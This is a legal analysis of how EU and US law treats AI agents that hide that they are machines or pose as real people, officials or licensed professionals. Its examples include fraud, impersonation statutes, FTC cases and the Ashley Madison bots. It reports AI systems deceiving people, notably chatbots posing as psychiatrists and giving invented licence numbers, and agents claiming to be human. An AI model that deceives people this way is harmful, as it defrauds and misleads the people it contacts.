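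*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents worsen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. In the travel company example, the system's provider may never see the instructions about Sophie, and the travel company may not know how reliably the agent discloses that it is an AI. If a separate company developed the model, that company has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to help.

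The deployer duties do not apply to people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity loses this exemption and, according to Digitalisierung & Recht, so would someone who uses an agent for a club. The exemption covers only the user, so the provider of a consumer agent still has to build in the notice.

The Act also excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a product's release. Researchers studying whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one therefore don't have to tell participants which is which. But the exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. If ARC repeated its GPT-4 test today with a worker in the EU, it would struggle to rely on that exclusion, because the worker would be a member of the public doing a paid job.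 ARC might argue instead that an unreleased model has no provider yet, because nobody has put it on the market or into service.

Police and other public bodies may use undisclosed AI agents to detect, investigate or prosecute crime if a law authorises this and protects third parties. The European Commission gives an AI undercover agent as an example. A chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still disclose that it is AI.

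The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators may well follow the guidelines until the Court rules, as AKOS does, but a provider can challenge any part that goes beyond the Act.

These gaps all concern people who could comply if they had to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) raises a different problem. If an attacker can fake an agent's identity, people cannot tell which system is contacting them, so even an honest provider's notice loses much of its value.

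### An agent built from open-source parts

Suppose a man looking for a flat in Vienna downloads an open-source model, an open-source program that turns models into agents, and an email tool. He runs them on a rented server and has the agent write to landlords as Anna, a tidy nurse with no pets. The agent easily meets the four scope tests, because it is an AI system that exchanges emails directly with people. The Act's exemption for open-source AI doesn't apply, since it excludes systems covered by Article 50. But it is hard to identify the system's provider.

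| Who | Is it the provider? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers of the model and the email tool | No | They published components, not a complete AI system |
| Publisher of the agent program | Perhaps | Only if the program is already a complete AI system when people download it |
| A letting agency that assembles the same parts for its own use | Yes | It puts a system into service under its own name |
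| The man in Vienna | Unclear | He built the system, but not obviously "under his own name" |

The letting agency's position is fairly settled. The European Commission treats an organisation that builds an interactive system for its own use as a provider, and Digitalisierung & Recht adds that it is also a deployer. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds an internal tool on Meta's Llama model and offers it to staff under the company's name. However, it describes running a model on one's own machines as a typical borderline case.

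It is harder to say whether the duty applies to the man, and the Commission's guidelines do not settle the point. A natural person can be a provider, and the exemption for private use removes only the duties of deployers. An authority could therefore argue that he built the agent, put it into service for himself and should have made it disclose that it was an AI. He would reply that the definition of a provider is aimed at those who offer a system under their own name or trademark, and that he offered nothing to anyone. If he is right, the agent has no provider and nobody has to notify the landlords.

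### Deepfakes and invented people

Article 50(4) partly fills the gap left by Article 50(1) by requiring deployers to label deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. As with the interaction notice, the duty applies even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a lighter form of disclosure.

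The word "existing" suggests that the duty covers only imitations of real people. The European Commission reads it more broadly, to include people who could plausibly exist, and lists realistic AI-generated personas as examples. The travel company would then have to label a generated photograph of Sophie, and perhaps her voice on the telephone, although she is invented. This reading suits the rule's purpose but fits its wording poorly, and a deployer could reasonably argue in court that it leaves the word "existing" without a meaning.

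A persona made only of text is not a deepfake. A separate rule requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That rule might cover the 200,000 posts in Desai and Riedl's example if a political consultancy published them in the EU. A private individual who ran the same campaign as a hobby would probably not be a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, even deepfakes fall outside the deployer's duty when someone makes them in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media.

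### Fines and enforcement

A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, while the limit for a small company with a turnover of €4 million would be €120,000. When setting the actual fine, the authority must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, among other things.

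National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company provides both the agent and the general-purpose model inside it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, the AI Office would supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would usually supervise a start-up's agent that runs on the same model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a deceived person does not need to have lost money, as a private plaintiff in California does. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the AI Office can pass a complaint to the right national authority if the complainant agrees.

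It is unclear whether those authorities can do the work. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledged that it would depend on member states designating their authorities and giving them enough resources. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

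Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that Germany gave the agency this job on 29 July 2026. Four weeks later, Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("supervision without supervisors") that the government planned no further posts in the agency's digital services and platforms area, despite it having far fewer staff than its calculated need.

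No fine or formal investigation under Article 50(1) appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office's first known steps concerned other duties. On 24 August it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler connects these requests with the Act's separate obligations for models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the number of recent safety incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' safety practices. Uuk also reports that an advisory body to the Commission has discussed AI agents as a possible topic for future work.

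### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also regulates businesses regardless of intent. Article 31 requires a business that offers a product or service using generative AI to tell users in advance that it runs on AI, and to label the output. Failing to give the advance notice carries a maximum fine of 30 million won, far below the EU's ceiling. The notice is for "users", meaning those who receive the product or service, so a stranger contacted by someone else's agent may not be entitled to one. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, focus on content. Providers must add visible or audible labels to chatbot text, synthetic voices and other generated material that could confuse the public, and must also label the file's metadata. Unlike Article 50(1), the Chinese measures bind users as well as providers. People who publish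 generated content online must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or hide a label. Neither the Korean article nor the Chinese measures require an agent to name the person it acts for.

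## Whether the agent impersonated a real person, an official or a professional

Bot-disclosure laws protect the person who receives an agent's message, while false-personation laws also protect the person whose name the agent used. False-personation laws can apply whether a human typed the lie or an agent generated it, as long as there is a human or company to hold responsible.

To impersonate someone, an agent must claim to be a particular person or to hold a particular position; hiding that it is a machine is not enough. The statutes also require some harmful purpose or further act, for a constitutional reason. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished people simply for lying about military medals.

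Many agents lawfully write in a real person's name. A woman who lets an agent answer her email and sign it "Maria" has consented to the use of her name, and the online-impersonation statutes of California and Texas apply only when the person has not consented. The hatchback owner's agent, which wrote "I'm around after ten" as if it were her, also had her permission.

### The elements of the offence

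The email to an accounts clerk in the finance director's name, asking for an urgent transfer, fits an offence under section 528.5 of the California Penal Code, added by the California Legislature's *SB 1411* (2010). The section applies to anyone who knowingly and without consent "credibly impersonates another actual person" online or by other electronic means to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine, a year in county jail, or both. Anyone who suffers damage or loss, possibly including the director and the company, can also sue.

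An impersonation is credible under section 528.5 if someone would reasonably believe that "the defendant was or is the person who was impersonated". This wording fits agents slightly awkwardly, because a clerk who gets an agent's email in a director's name believes that the director wrote it, but has never heard of the defendant who set the agent running. A court would probably treat the email as the defendant's own, as it would a letter that the defendant had a secretary type.

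California's general impersonation offence, in Public.law's *Penal Code section 529*, requires the impostor to do something in the assumed character. The act can be standing bail for someone, signing a document in another person's name so that others will rely on it, or doing anything that might make the impersonated person liable to a lawsuit or a payment, or that might benefit anyone. The last category does not mention an intent to defraud, so asking a clerk for money seems to be enough, even if the clerk never pays. The maximum fine is $10,000, and a court can impose a year in county jail or a longer felony sentence.

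New York's Penal Law 190.25, set out in the New York State Senate's *Criminal impersonation in the second degree*, makes it an offence to impersonate "another" and act in that character with intent to obtain a benefit, or to injure or defraud someone. The law also prohibits pretending to represent a person or organisation with the same intent. Posing as a public servant to make someone submit to official authority or rely on the pretence is also an offence. The offence is a class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to 364 days in jail. Posing as a police officer or federal law enforcement officer can be a first-degree offence, which is a felony according to Public.law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 190.26*.

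In Texas, the penalty depends on how the message is sent. Under the text in WomensLaw's *§ 33.07. Online Impersonation*, using another person's "name or persona" without consent to create a web page or send messages through a social network or other website is a third-degree felony, punishable by two to ten years in prison. The impostor must intend to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten someone. Emails and text messages fall under a separate provision, and the offense is usually a misdemeanor. The fake director's request is therefore a much less serious crime by email than on a social network.

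In Bennett & Bennett's *Felonious Political Advertising* (2018), a Texas defence lawyer points out that "harm" in the Texas statute includes any disadvantage, so a fake political web page could be a felony. But the statute gives a defence to social networks, internet providers and other "interactive computer services". A company that offers an AI agent through a website might try to use this defence, although it suits a company that carries other people's messages better than one whose product writes the messages itself.

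Federal law makes it a separate offence to pose as a federal officer or employee. Under the text in *18 USC Sec. 912*, published by the Syracuse University research centre TRAC, the impostor must either act as an officer or use the pretence to demand or obtain money, a document or something else of value. The maximum prison sentence is three years. Congress removed the phrase about intent to defraud in 1948, and according to the revision note, the phrase was "meaningless" in light of a Supreme Court decision. An agent that poses as a tax officer and demands a copy of someone's passport therefore meets the description even if nobody loses money. Prosecutions are rare, with TRAC counting about 21, and 16 convictions, in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026.

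Prosecutors have mostly used these laws against people who write the lies themselves. In a California case described by Reason, for example, forged online posts made violent and racist threats in real people's names, and someone then alerted a victim's employer to one of them. The main charge appears to have been under section 528.5. An agent could produce posts like these in bulk, but prosecutors would still have to prove that a person had one of the purposes listed in the statute.

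### Emails in other scholars' names

The fullest judicial discussion of online impersonation in New York came from a dispute over who wrote the Dead Sea Scrolls. Raphael Golb wanted to promote his father's theory and discredit scholars who disagreed with it. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *People v Golb* (2014), he opened email accounts in the names of four real people and sent messages from three of the accounts.

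Golb posed as Lawrence Schiffman, a professor at New York University (NYU), in messages to students, colleagues and university officials. In them, Schiffman appeared to confess to plagiarising Golb's father. An NYU official replied that a dean would investigate. Golb, still writing as Schiffman, forwarded this reply to the student newspaper and asked it not to mention the matter.

A jury convicted Golb on 30 counts, including 14 of criminal impersonation. Earlier cases under the statute had usually involved money or interference with government, but Golb's emails involved neither. He argued that if any benefit or injury counted, hurting someone's feelings would be a crime. The court agreed that not every benefit or injury should count, but held that injury to reputation did, since many academics value their reputation as much as their property. It upheld nine of the impersonation counts because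 Golb had intended "real harm" rather than a prank.

The court threw out the other five counts. It dismissed four because Golb had only opened email accounts, and opening an account without using it does no substantial harm. The fifth concerned an email in the name of Jonathan Seidel, another scholar, that asked a museum curator for her opinion of the competing theories. Golb had used Seidel's name, but the email did not prove that he meant to injure anyone.

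If an agent registers a hundred email addresses in the names of its user's rivals, the user has probably not yet committed this offence in New York. Sending a polite question from one of those addresses may not be enough either, but sending a false confession would be if the prosecution can show that the user intended the harm. California's section 528.5 could apply as soon as the agent registers the addresses, because it expressly includes opening an email account in another person's name, but the user must still have a harmful or fraudulent purpose.

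Chief Judge Lippman would have dismissed the whole indictment. He thought the statute was so broad that prosecutors could use it against almost any pseudonymous message, and that the proper remedy for a damaged reputation was a civil lawsuit. Golb was also convicted of forgery based on the same emails. Patterson Belknap's *Of Dead Sea Scrolls and Criminal Impersonation* explains that a federal appeals court later reversed some of those convictions because forgery requires an intent to cheat, defraud or deprive someone by deception, not just an intent to deceive. A prosecutor who relied on forgery law would therefore need to prove more than that an agent's user wanted to mislead readers about who was writing.

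### When using a name is aggravated identity theft

A person commits the federal offence of aggravated identity theft by knowingly using another person's "means of identification" in relation to one of a list of other crimes, such as wire fraud. The offence adds a mandatory two years in prison to the sentence for the other crime.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dubin v. United States* (2023) narrowed the offence of aggravated identity theft. David Dubin helped his father run a psychological services company, which billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for testing by a licensed psychologist when a less qualified employee had done the work. The total reimbursement was only $338. Because the claim included the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors charged Dubin with aggravated identity theft as well as healthcare fraud.

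The Court rejected the extra charge. On the government's reading, a lawyer who rounded 2.9 hours up to 3 and billed a client electronically would be an identity thief. The Court held that misuse of the identification must be "at the crux" of what makes the conduct criminal. It used a lower court's rule of thumb that separates lies about *who* received a service from lies about *how* or *when* it was provided. An ambulance company that exaggerates its mileage lies about how it carried its patients, even though their names appear on the bills, whereas a pharmacist who opens a bank account in a patient's name lies about who is opening it.

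If a clinic had an agent inflate every bill it prepared, this would not be aggravated identity theft after *Dubin*, even though the bills would contain real patients' names. The case of the fake finance director is different, since the clerk would transfer the money only because of who seemed to be asking. If the email was part of a wire fraud, whoever was guilty of that fraud could face the additional two years.

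### Invented personas

Golb also wrote under pseudonyms. He complained to Duke University as "Peter Kaufman, Ph.D." about Stephen Goranson, a library clerk who had criticised the theories of Golb's father. The university's provost replied that a supervisor was speaking to Goranson about his obligations. Although the complaint caused trouble for Goranson, the impersonation convictions that survived were all for emails sent in the names of real scholars.

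The main gap in false-personation law is its treatment of invented people. California's section 528.5 requires an "actual person", so it clearly does not cover an invented one. Aggravated identity theft requires the identification of "another person". An agent that makes up a common name may happen to choose one that belongs to somebody, but this would not usually help a prosecutor. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must know that the identification belongs to a real person.

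It is less clear whether California's section 529 covers impersonating an invented person, because it refers only to "another". One part depends on what liability the act might create for "the person falsely personated", which makes little sense if that person does not exist. A prosecutor could rely instead on the words about a benefit to the impostor, but would still have to explain who "another" was. New York's offence of impersonating "another" has the same problem. Lippman's warning about pseudonyms assumes a broad reading, which the court did not have to adopt to decide the case.

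Posing as an invented person is easier to prosecute if that person claims to work for somebody. New York's provision on pretended representatives would cover an agent that calls itself Daniel from the fraud team of a real bank, even if no such employee exists. Texas's email provision might also apply, since it covers names and domain addresses "belonging to any person", and Texas criminal law generally treats companies as persons. The federal offence of posing as an officer does not require the use of a real officer's name.

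The table assumes that a human had whatever intent the statute requires.

| Whom the agent claims to be | California 528.5 | California 529 | New York 190.25 | Texas 33.07 | 18 U.S.C. 912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's real finance director | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An invented employee of a real bank | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Perhaps, if the message uses the bank's name or domain | No |
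| An invented federal tax officer | No | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| An invented private person | No | Doubtful | Probably not | No | No |

New York's provision on representatives might even help when a bot conceals whom it works for. If the bot that books restaurant tables for a reseller claimed to be booking for a particular diner who had never heard of it, it would be pretending to represent that person in order to obtain a benefit. The provision would not apply if the bot declined to name anyone.

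None of the statutes clearly covers an ordinary invented person with no employer or office. If the flat-hunter in Vienna wrote to landlords in New York instead, his agent could probably call itself Anna without breaking the false-personation law. Using thousands of imaginary citizens, as in the campaign against two politicians that Desai and Riedl describe, would be just as hard to prosecute under these laws. A prosecutor would have to consider the personas' purpose and whether fraud or election law covered it.

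### Copied faces and voices

Some newer laws protect a person's face or voice as well as their name. They build on the right of publicity. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 article from the law firm Wiley, describes this right as protection against unauthorised commercial use of someone's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. The right traditionally applied to advertisements and merchandise. An agent that phones an employee in a copy of the chief executive's voice may be using that voice for a quite different purpose.

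Washington has both criminal and civil laws against forged digital likenesses. According to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026), the state had already extended its criminal impersonation statute to cover people who distribute a forged digital likeness to defraud, harass or threaten the person it shows. A separate civil law, in force since 11 June 2026, raises the potential civil penalty to $3,000. The person depicted can also recover actual losses, the profits from the forgery, and compensation for suffering or humiliation.

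The civil law may be vulnerable to legal challenge because it covers more than commercial uses. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* notes that courts have long allowed more regulation of advertising than of news, commentary and political speech. A court might therefore uphold the law when a company uses a fake celebrity to sell insurance, but not when a satirist uses one.

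A Pennsylvania deepfake law from September 2025 makes it a crime to create or distribute a forged likeness with fraudulent or injurious intent, or to help others do so. According to Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability*, the law also applies when someone reasonably should have known that the material was forged. This could make it harder for someone who distributes an agent's work to claim they didn't know where a voice or picture came from. The basic offence carries up to five years in jail and a fine of $1,500 to $10,000. Using the forgery to defraud, coerce or steal from someone can bring up to seven years.

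California's *SB 11* proposed to clarify that false impersonation includes using a digital replica with intent to impersonate someone. Section 528.5 would probably cover many such cases anyway, since the phrase "other electronic means" does not distinguish between a copied voice and a typed name. Other states are concentrating on commercial rights. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* reports that several are considering protecting these rights for up to 100 years after a person's death.

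Likeness laws do little to stop impersonation in text. The email to the accounts clerk copies the director's name but not her face or voice, so the older offences remain more useful. Most likeness laws also require a real person, so, like section 528.5, they do not cover invented people. A limited exception is a New York law, passed in December 2025, that requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning generated performers who do not resemble any identifiable real performer.

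An invented spokeswoman in a video advertisement therefore needs a disclosure in New York, but the law does not cover the same character chatting with customers outside an advertisement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) says it is not yet clear what counts as adequate disclosure, and that courts may borrow the standards for paid influencers. The law could also face a federal challenge, because President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's goals. However, Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) suggests that the administration may regard this disclosure law as outside the order.

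### Doctors, therapists and lawyers

Laws can cover invented people much more easily when they claim a professional licence. A licensing law protects the public's ability to rely on the licence, so it doesn't matter whether a fake doctor uses a real doctor's name.

California already prohibited unlicensed people from using certain professional titles and terms in health care. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, makes those prohibitions enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI systems that use the terms in their advertising or conversations. It also prohibits AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed human. The professional licensing boards enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

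Orrick describes Tennessee's SB 1580 as a ban on AI systems presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, and dates it to 1 July 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Tennessee with Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont, but a ban on posing as a therapist is narrower than a ban on AI therapy. On Orrick's description, a chatbot in Tennessee could still discuss someone's anxiety as long as it did not claim to be licensed.

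Neither AB 489 nor SB 1580 covers impersonation of lawyers. Orrick reports that a growing number of statutes prohibit chatbots from impersonating licensed professionals, including lawyers, and that the proposed federal CHATBOT Act has a similar aim. Without such a statute, a state would have to rely on its ordinary rules against practising law without a licence.

Pennsylvania has used its ordinary medical licensing law against an AI company. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, the Pennsylvania Department of State asks a court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine unlawfully. The company runs Character.AI, where users create characters for other people to chat with. A state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

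The investigator said he felt sad, tired and unmotivated. The character, Emilie, mentioned depression, offered an assessment, and said it was within her remit as a doctor to judge whether medication could help. When he asked if she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave him an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times, through messages or other means.

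A false-personation charge would have been difficult because no one had taken a real psychiatrist's identity to create Emilie. The licensing law avoids this problem by prohibiting anyone without a licence from practising medicine or attempting to offer to practise it. A court can order them to stop without proof that anyone was injured. The provision the state relies on does not mention intent, so the state does not need to show that anyone at the company wanted Emilie to invent a licence number.

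It does have to show that the company was practising medicine. Character Technologies could argue that users create the characters and that conversations with them are fiction. The false licence number weakens that argument, because the investigator asked a factual question about the state he lived in. A news search in early December 2026 found no ruling in the case.

White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, reports the same problem in other products. A reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA described symptoms to doctor characters and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. On some sites the reporter had to write the description that produced a doctor, so part of the pretence came from the user. The test is good evidence that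 these systems will invent a credential, but it does not show how often they mislead people who have not asked for a doctor.

Private plaintiffs have also begun to allege unlicensed practice. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. Both complaints focus on the advice rather than on a stolen identity. If courts accept that theory, a developer could be liable for an agent that acts as a doctor even if the agent discloses that it is an AI.

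## Whether the deception was fraud or an unfair business practice

Fraud law covers lies told to get money or property, so a prosecutor can build a case on an agent's invented persona as well as on a stolen one. Consumer-protection law is broader still, because a business can break it without meaning to deceive anyone.

### The elements of wire fraud

The main federal fraud offence for online deception is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Apart from the use of an electronic communication, which any email or phone call satisfies, a prosecutor must prove:

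- a scheme to deceive someone;
- a false statement that is material, meaning that it bears on the other person's decision;
- an intent to defraud; and
- money or property as an object of the scheme.

Until the Supreme Court settled the question in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), federal courts disagreed about whether the defendant must also have intended to cause the victim a financial loss. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required a share of the work to go to a disadvantaged business, and he promised to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one. But that business only passed invoices along for a small fee. The painting work was good, the state paid for it, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

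Kousisis argued that the state had received what it paid for. The Court upheld his conviction anyway, because the statute covers schemes to "obtain" money, and a person obtains money even when giving equal value in return. A business whose agent lies to win a sale therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that the goods were worth the price. Wire fraud reaches further in this respect than a private claim based on California's BOT Act, because the plaintiff in such a claim must have lost money or property.

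In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the theory that depriving people of useful information about a deal is itself a fraud on their property. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) suggests that the difference between *Ciminelli* and *Kousisis* may lie largely in how prosecutors frame the charge. Prosecutors would probably fail if they charged only that an agent denied customers the knowledge that they were talking to a machine, but they would have a better chance if they charged that the agent's user took the customers' money through that lie.

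### When "I am human" is material

The Court left open how important a lie must be, because Kousisis had not disputed that his lies were material. He favoured the traditional test, under which a false statement is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the speaker knew or should have known that the particular listener would. The government proposed a narrower test, under which a lie is material only if it goes to the "very essence" of the bargain.

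The choice of test could decide a case about the hatchback. Suppose the buyer asks whether the seller is a real person, and the agent, on the owner's instructions, says yes. The buyer is paying for a car, so the lie probably doesn't go to the essence of the bargain. But under the traditional test, a prosecutor could cite the owner's belief that people haggle harder with machines as evidence that she knew the lie would matter.

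Old cases give the prosecutor some support. The Court relied on one from Maine in 1840, in which a man gave a colt and five dollars for a horse because the seller said it was "the Charley". The seller had given him a different horse, and claiming that it was just as good was no defence. But that lie was about the identity of the thing sold. "I am human" is as important only where the customer is buying human company or human work, as with a dating site, a private tutor or a counselling service. In those cases, the lie should be material under either test.

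Justice Thomas, who joined the Court's opinion, doubted that the promise about paint supplies was material. He pointed to an earlier case about government contracts, in which the Court treated continued payment despite known breaches as strong evidence that a requirement was not material. A defence lawyer could argue by analogy that customers who keep buying after learning they have been dealing with an AI agent did not consider that fact material.

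Justice Gorsuch worried that the Court's approach made harmless lies federal crimes. According to the Congressional Research Service, his example was a babysitter who conceals her criminal record, looks after the children very well and collects her pay. He would have required proof that the victim did not get what he bargained for. Parents who paid for a human tutor and got software could meet that requirement even if the software taught well, but the hatchback buyer, who got the promised car, could not.

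### Lies told for influence, access or harassment

Many deceptive agents will seek something other than money. The Court's earlier decisions exclude schemes aimed at a government's power to regulate, or at intangible interests such as honest government. The fake comments on net neutrality sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 were meant to influence a rule. Desai and Riedl's 200,000 posts about two politicians would deprive readers only of a fair picture of public opinion. A client may pay a consultancy to run such a campaign, but the client isn't the person deceived.

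It is harder to say whether an agent commits fraud when it lies to gain access. An agent that claims to be human to join a private forum gains entry, which is not property in the traditional sense. An agent that poses as a colleague to get an unpublished merger plan may have obtained property, because the Court has long treated a business's confidential information as its property. The TaskRabbit case falls somewhere between these two. The worker gave labour, and a prosecutor would have to show that the labour counted as property and was an object of the scheme.

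Harassment usually falls outside wire fraud too. Raphael Golb sent emails in Lawrence Schiffman's name to damage Schiffman's reputation, not to get his money. Even if Schiffman had lost his salary as a result, a court might call the loss an "incidental byproduct" of the scheme, which the Supreme Court has said is not enough for wire fraud.

Other offences cover some of these lies. For instance, making a materially false statement to the federal government is a federal crime even without a scheme to obtain money. Ordinary people and private organisations have no such general protection when a machine lies to them.

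### Deceptive-practices law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act without proving fraud. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in or affecting commerce. Under the agency's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead or that any particular customer was misled.

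The difference between fraud and a deceptive practice matters most when the agent made up the lie. A company that learns only afterwards that its sales agent told customers "I'm a real person" may have had no intent to defraud, but it may still have engaged in a deceptive practice. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, which would make its case easier. If the agent never said whether it was a bot, the agency would have to show that the silence was misleading and that customers would have acted differently if they had known. Section 5 therefore imposes no general duty to disclose a bot.

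The Act also gives consumers no right to sue, although most states have similar laws and many of those allow consumer suits. The FTC can recover little money under the Act alone. It generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first breach of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the power the agency had usually relied on to obtain refunds in federal court.

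### The Ashley Madison case

The clearest case of a business making money from bots that posed as people is still the FTC's action against Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The site had 19 million American members. Men could join for free but had to pay to send messages and use other features. According to the FTC's complaint, until August 2014 the operators used fake profiles of women to attract customers and turn free members into paying ones.

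Software wrote many of the messages sent from the fake profiles. Reuters reported in July 2016 that the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in a report commissioned by the company, had confirmed that computer programs impersonated women and struck up conversations with paying men. The company shut down the fake profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014 and elsewhere by late 2015, but some American users exchanged messages with foreign bots until late 2015.

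The FTC, thirteen states and the District of Columbia announced a settlement on 14 December 2016, more than two years after the practice ended, according to the complaint. The FTC's judgment was for $8.75 million, but because of the company's finances, the agency suspended most of it once the company had paid $828,500. The states and the District received another $828,500. The company paid about $1.66 million in total, less than ten cents for each American member.

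The payment also covered claims unrelated to the bots. Hackers had stolen and published the site's customer data in 2015, and the complaint also accused the company of poor security, of displaying a security award it had never won and of keeping the data of people who had paid for a "Full Delete". The settlement does not divide the money between these claims. It shows that, years before language models, the FTC could treat the use of fake people as an ordinary deceptive practice, even without a bot law or a real woman whose identity had been stolen.

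The FTC would probably find it harder to get money on the same facts today. It would need a statute or rule that authorizes refunds or penalties, and its newest rule on impersonation does not cover made-up romantic partners.

### The Impersonation Rule

That rule, the Government and Business Impersonation Rule, took effect in April 2024. As the FTC summarises it, nobody may "materially and falsely pose as" a government body, a business or an officer of either, or misrepresent an affiliation with one, in or affecting commerce. The agent that emails an accounts clerk as the finance director breaks the rule, as does the agent that poses as "Daniel from the fraud team" of a real bank, whether or not the deception is deliberate.

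The rule restores much of the FTC's power to recover money. The agency can sue in federal court for refunds and for civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. That maximum still applied in 2026, according to *FTC Enforcement Priorities*, a review by the law firm AGG. For penalties, however, the defendant's state of mind matters again. Under the FTC Act, the agency must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied this knowledge. A company that didn't know its agent was posing as a bank might therefore owe refunds but no penalty.

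By June 2026 the FTC had brought a dozen actions under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. Its 2025 cases were:

- American Tax Service, over a scheme posing as the federal tax authority;
- MediaAlpha, over government impersonation to sell health insurance, which the company settled for $45 million;
- Click Profit, over a money-making scheme that impersonated businesses;
- Blackstone Legal, over demands for debts that did not exist; and
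- Accelerated Debt Settlement, over debt relief sold to older people in the name of government and businesses.

In April 2026 the FTC added Innovative Partners, whose operators it accuses of posing as the government and large insurers to sell health plans. The FTC (2026) announced another suit over government impersonation on 22 October. A week later, the news site Newsroom America reported that the total for consumers had passed $80 million and that the agency had taken down 19 websites that impersonated the FTC.

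The FTC often combines the rule with other laws. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, describes a debt-relief case in which the agency also used a statute that bans obtaining people's financial account information through false statements. A court temporarily halted the business. The statute is useful when an AI agent is used to obtain bank details rather than an immediate payment.

These sums are small compared with the $3.5 billion Americans reported losing to impostor scams in 2025. That total includes nearly $1 billion lost to people posing as businesses and about $920 million lost to people posing as the government. The FTC's June descriptions of its six named cases do not mention AI agents, and each case concerns an identifiable business. The cases show that the FTC can recover money from a company with an address and a bank account, but they are little evidence of what it could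 recover from a stranger running an agent abroad.

### The stalled extension to individuals and tool suppliers

The rule does not cover an agent that poses as a grandson in trouble or as a famous actor. In March 2024 the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed to extend it to impersonation of individuals. It also proposed to make suppliers liable for providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used for unlawful impersonation. The supplier proposal could have applied to a company selling voice-cloning software or an AI agent.

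The supplier proposal drew most of the opposition. According to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2024) that December, technology groups said the proposal would force companies to police their customers and would discourage useful products. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected in particular to making suppliers liable for what they should have known but did not. The firm and a software trade association both supported covering the impersonation of individuals.

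The agency said in the notice that it would not go ahead with the supplier proposal "at this time". It held a hearing on the impersonation of individuals on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration changed. The consumer group Truth in Advertising spoke at the hearing, according to its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*.

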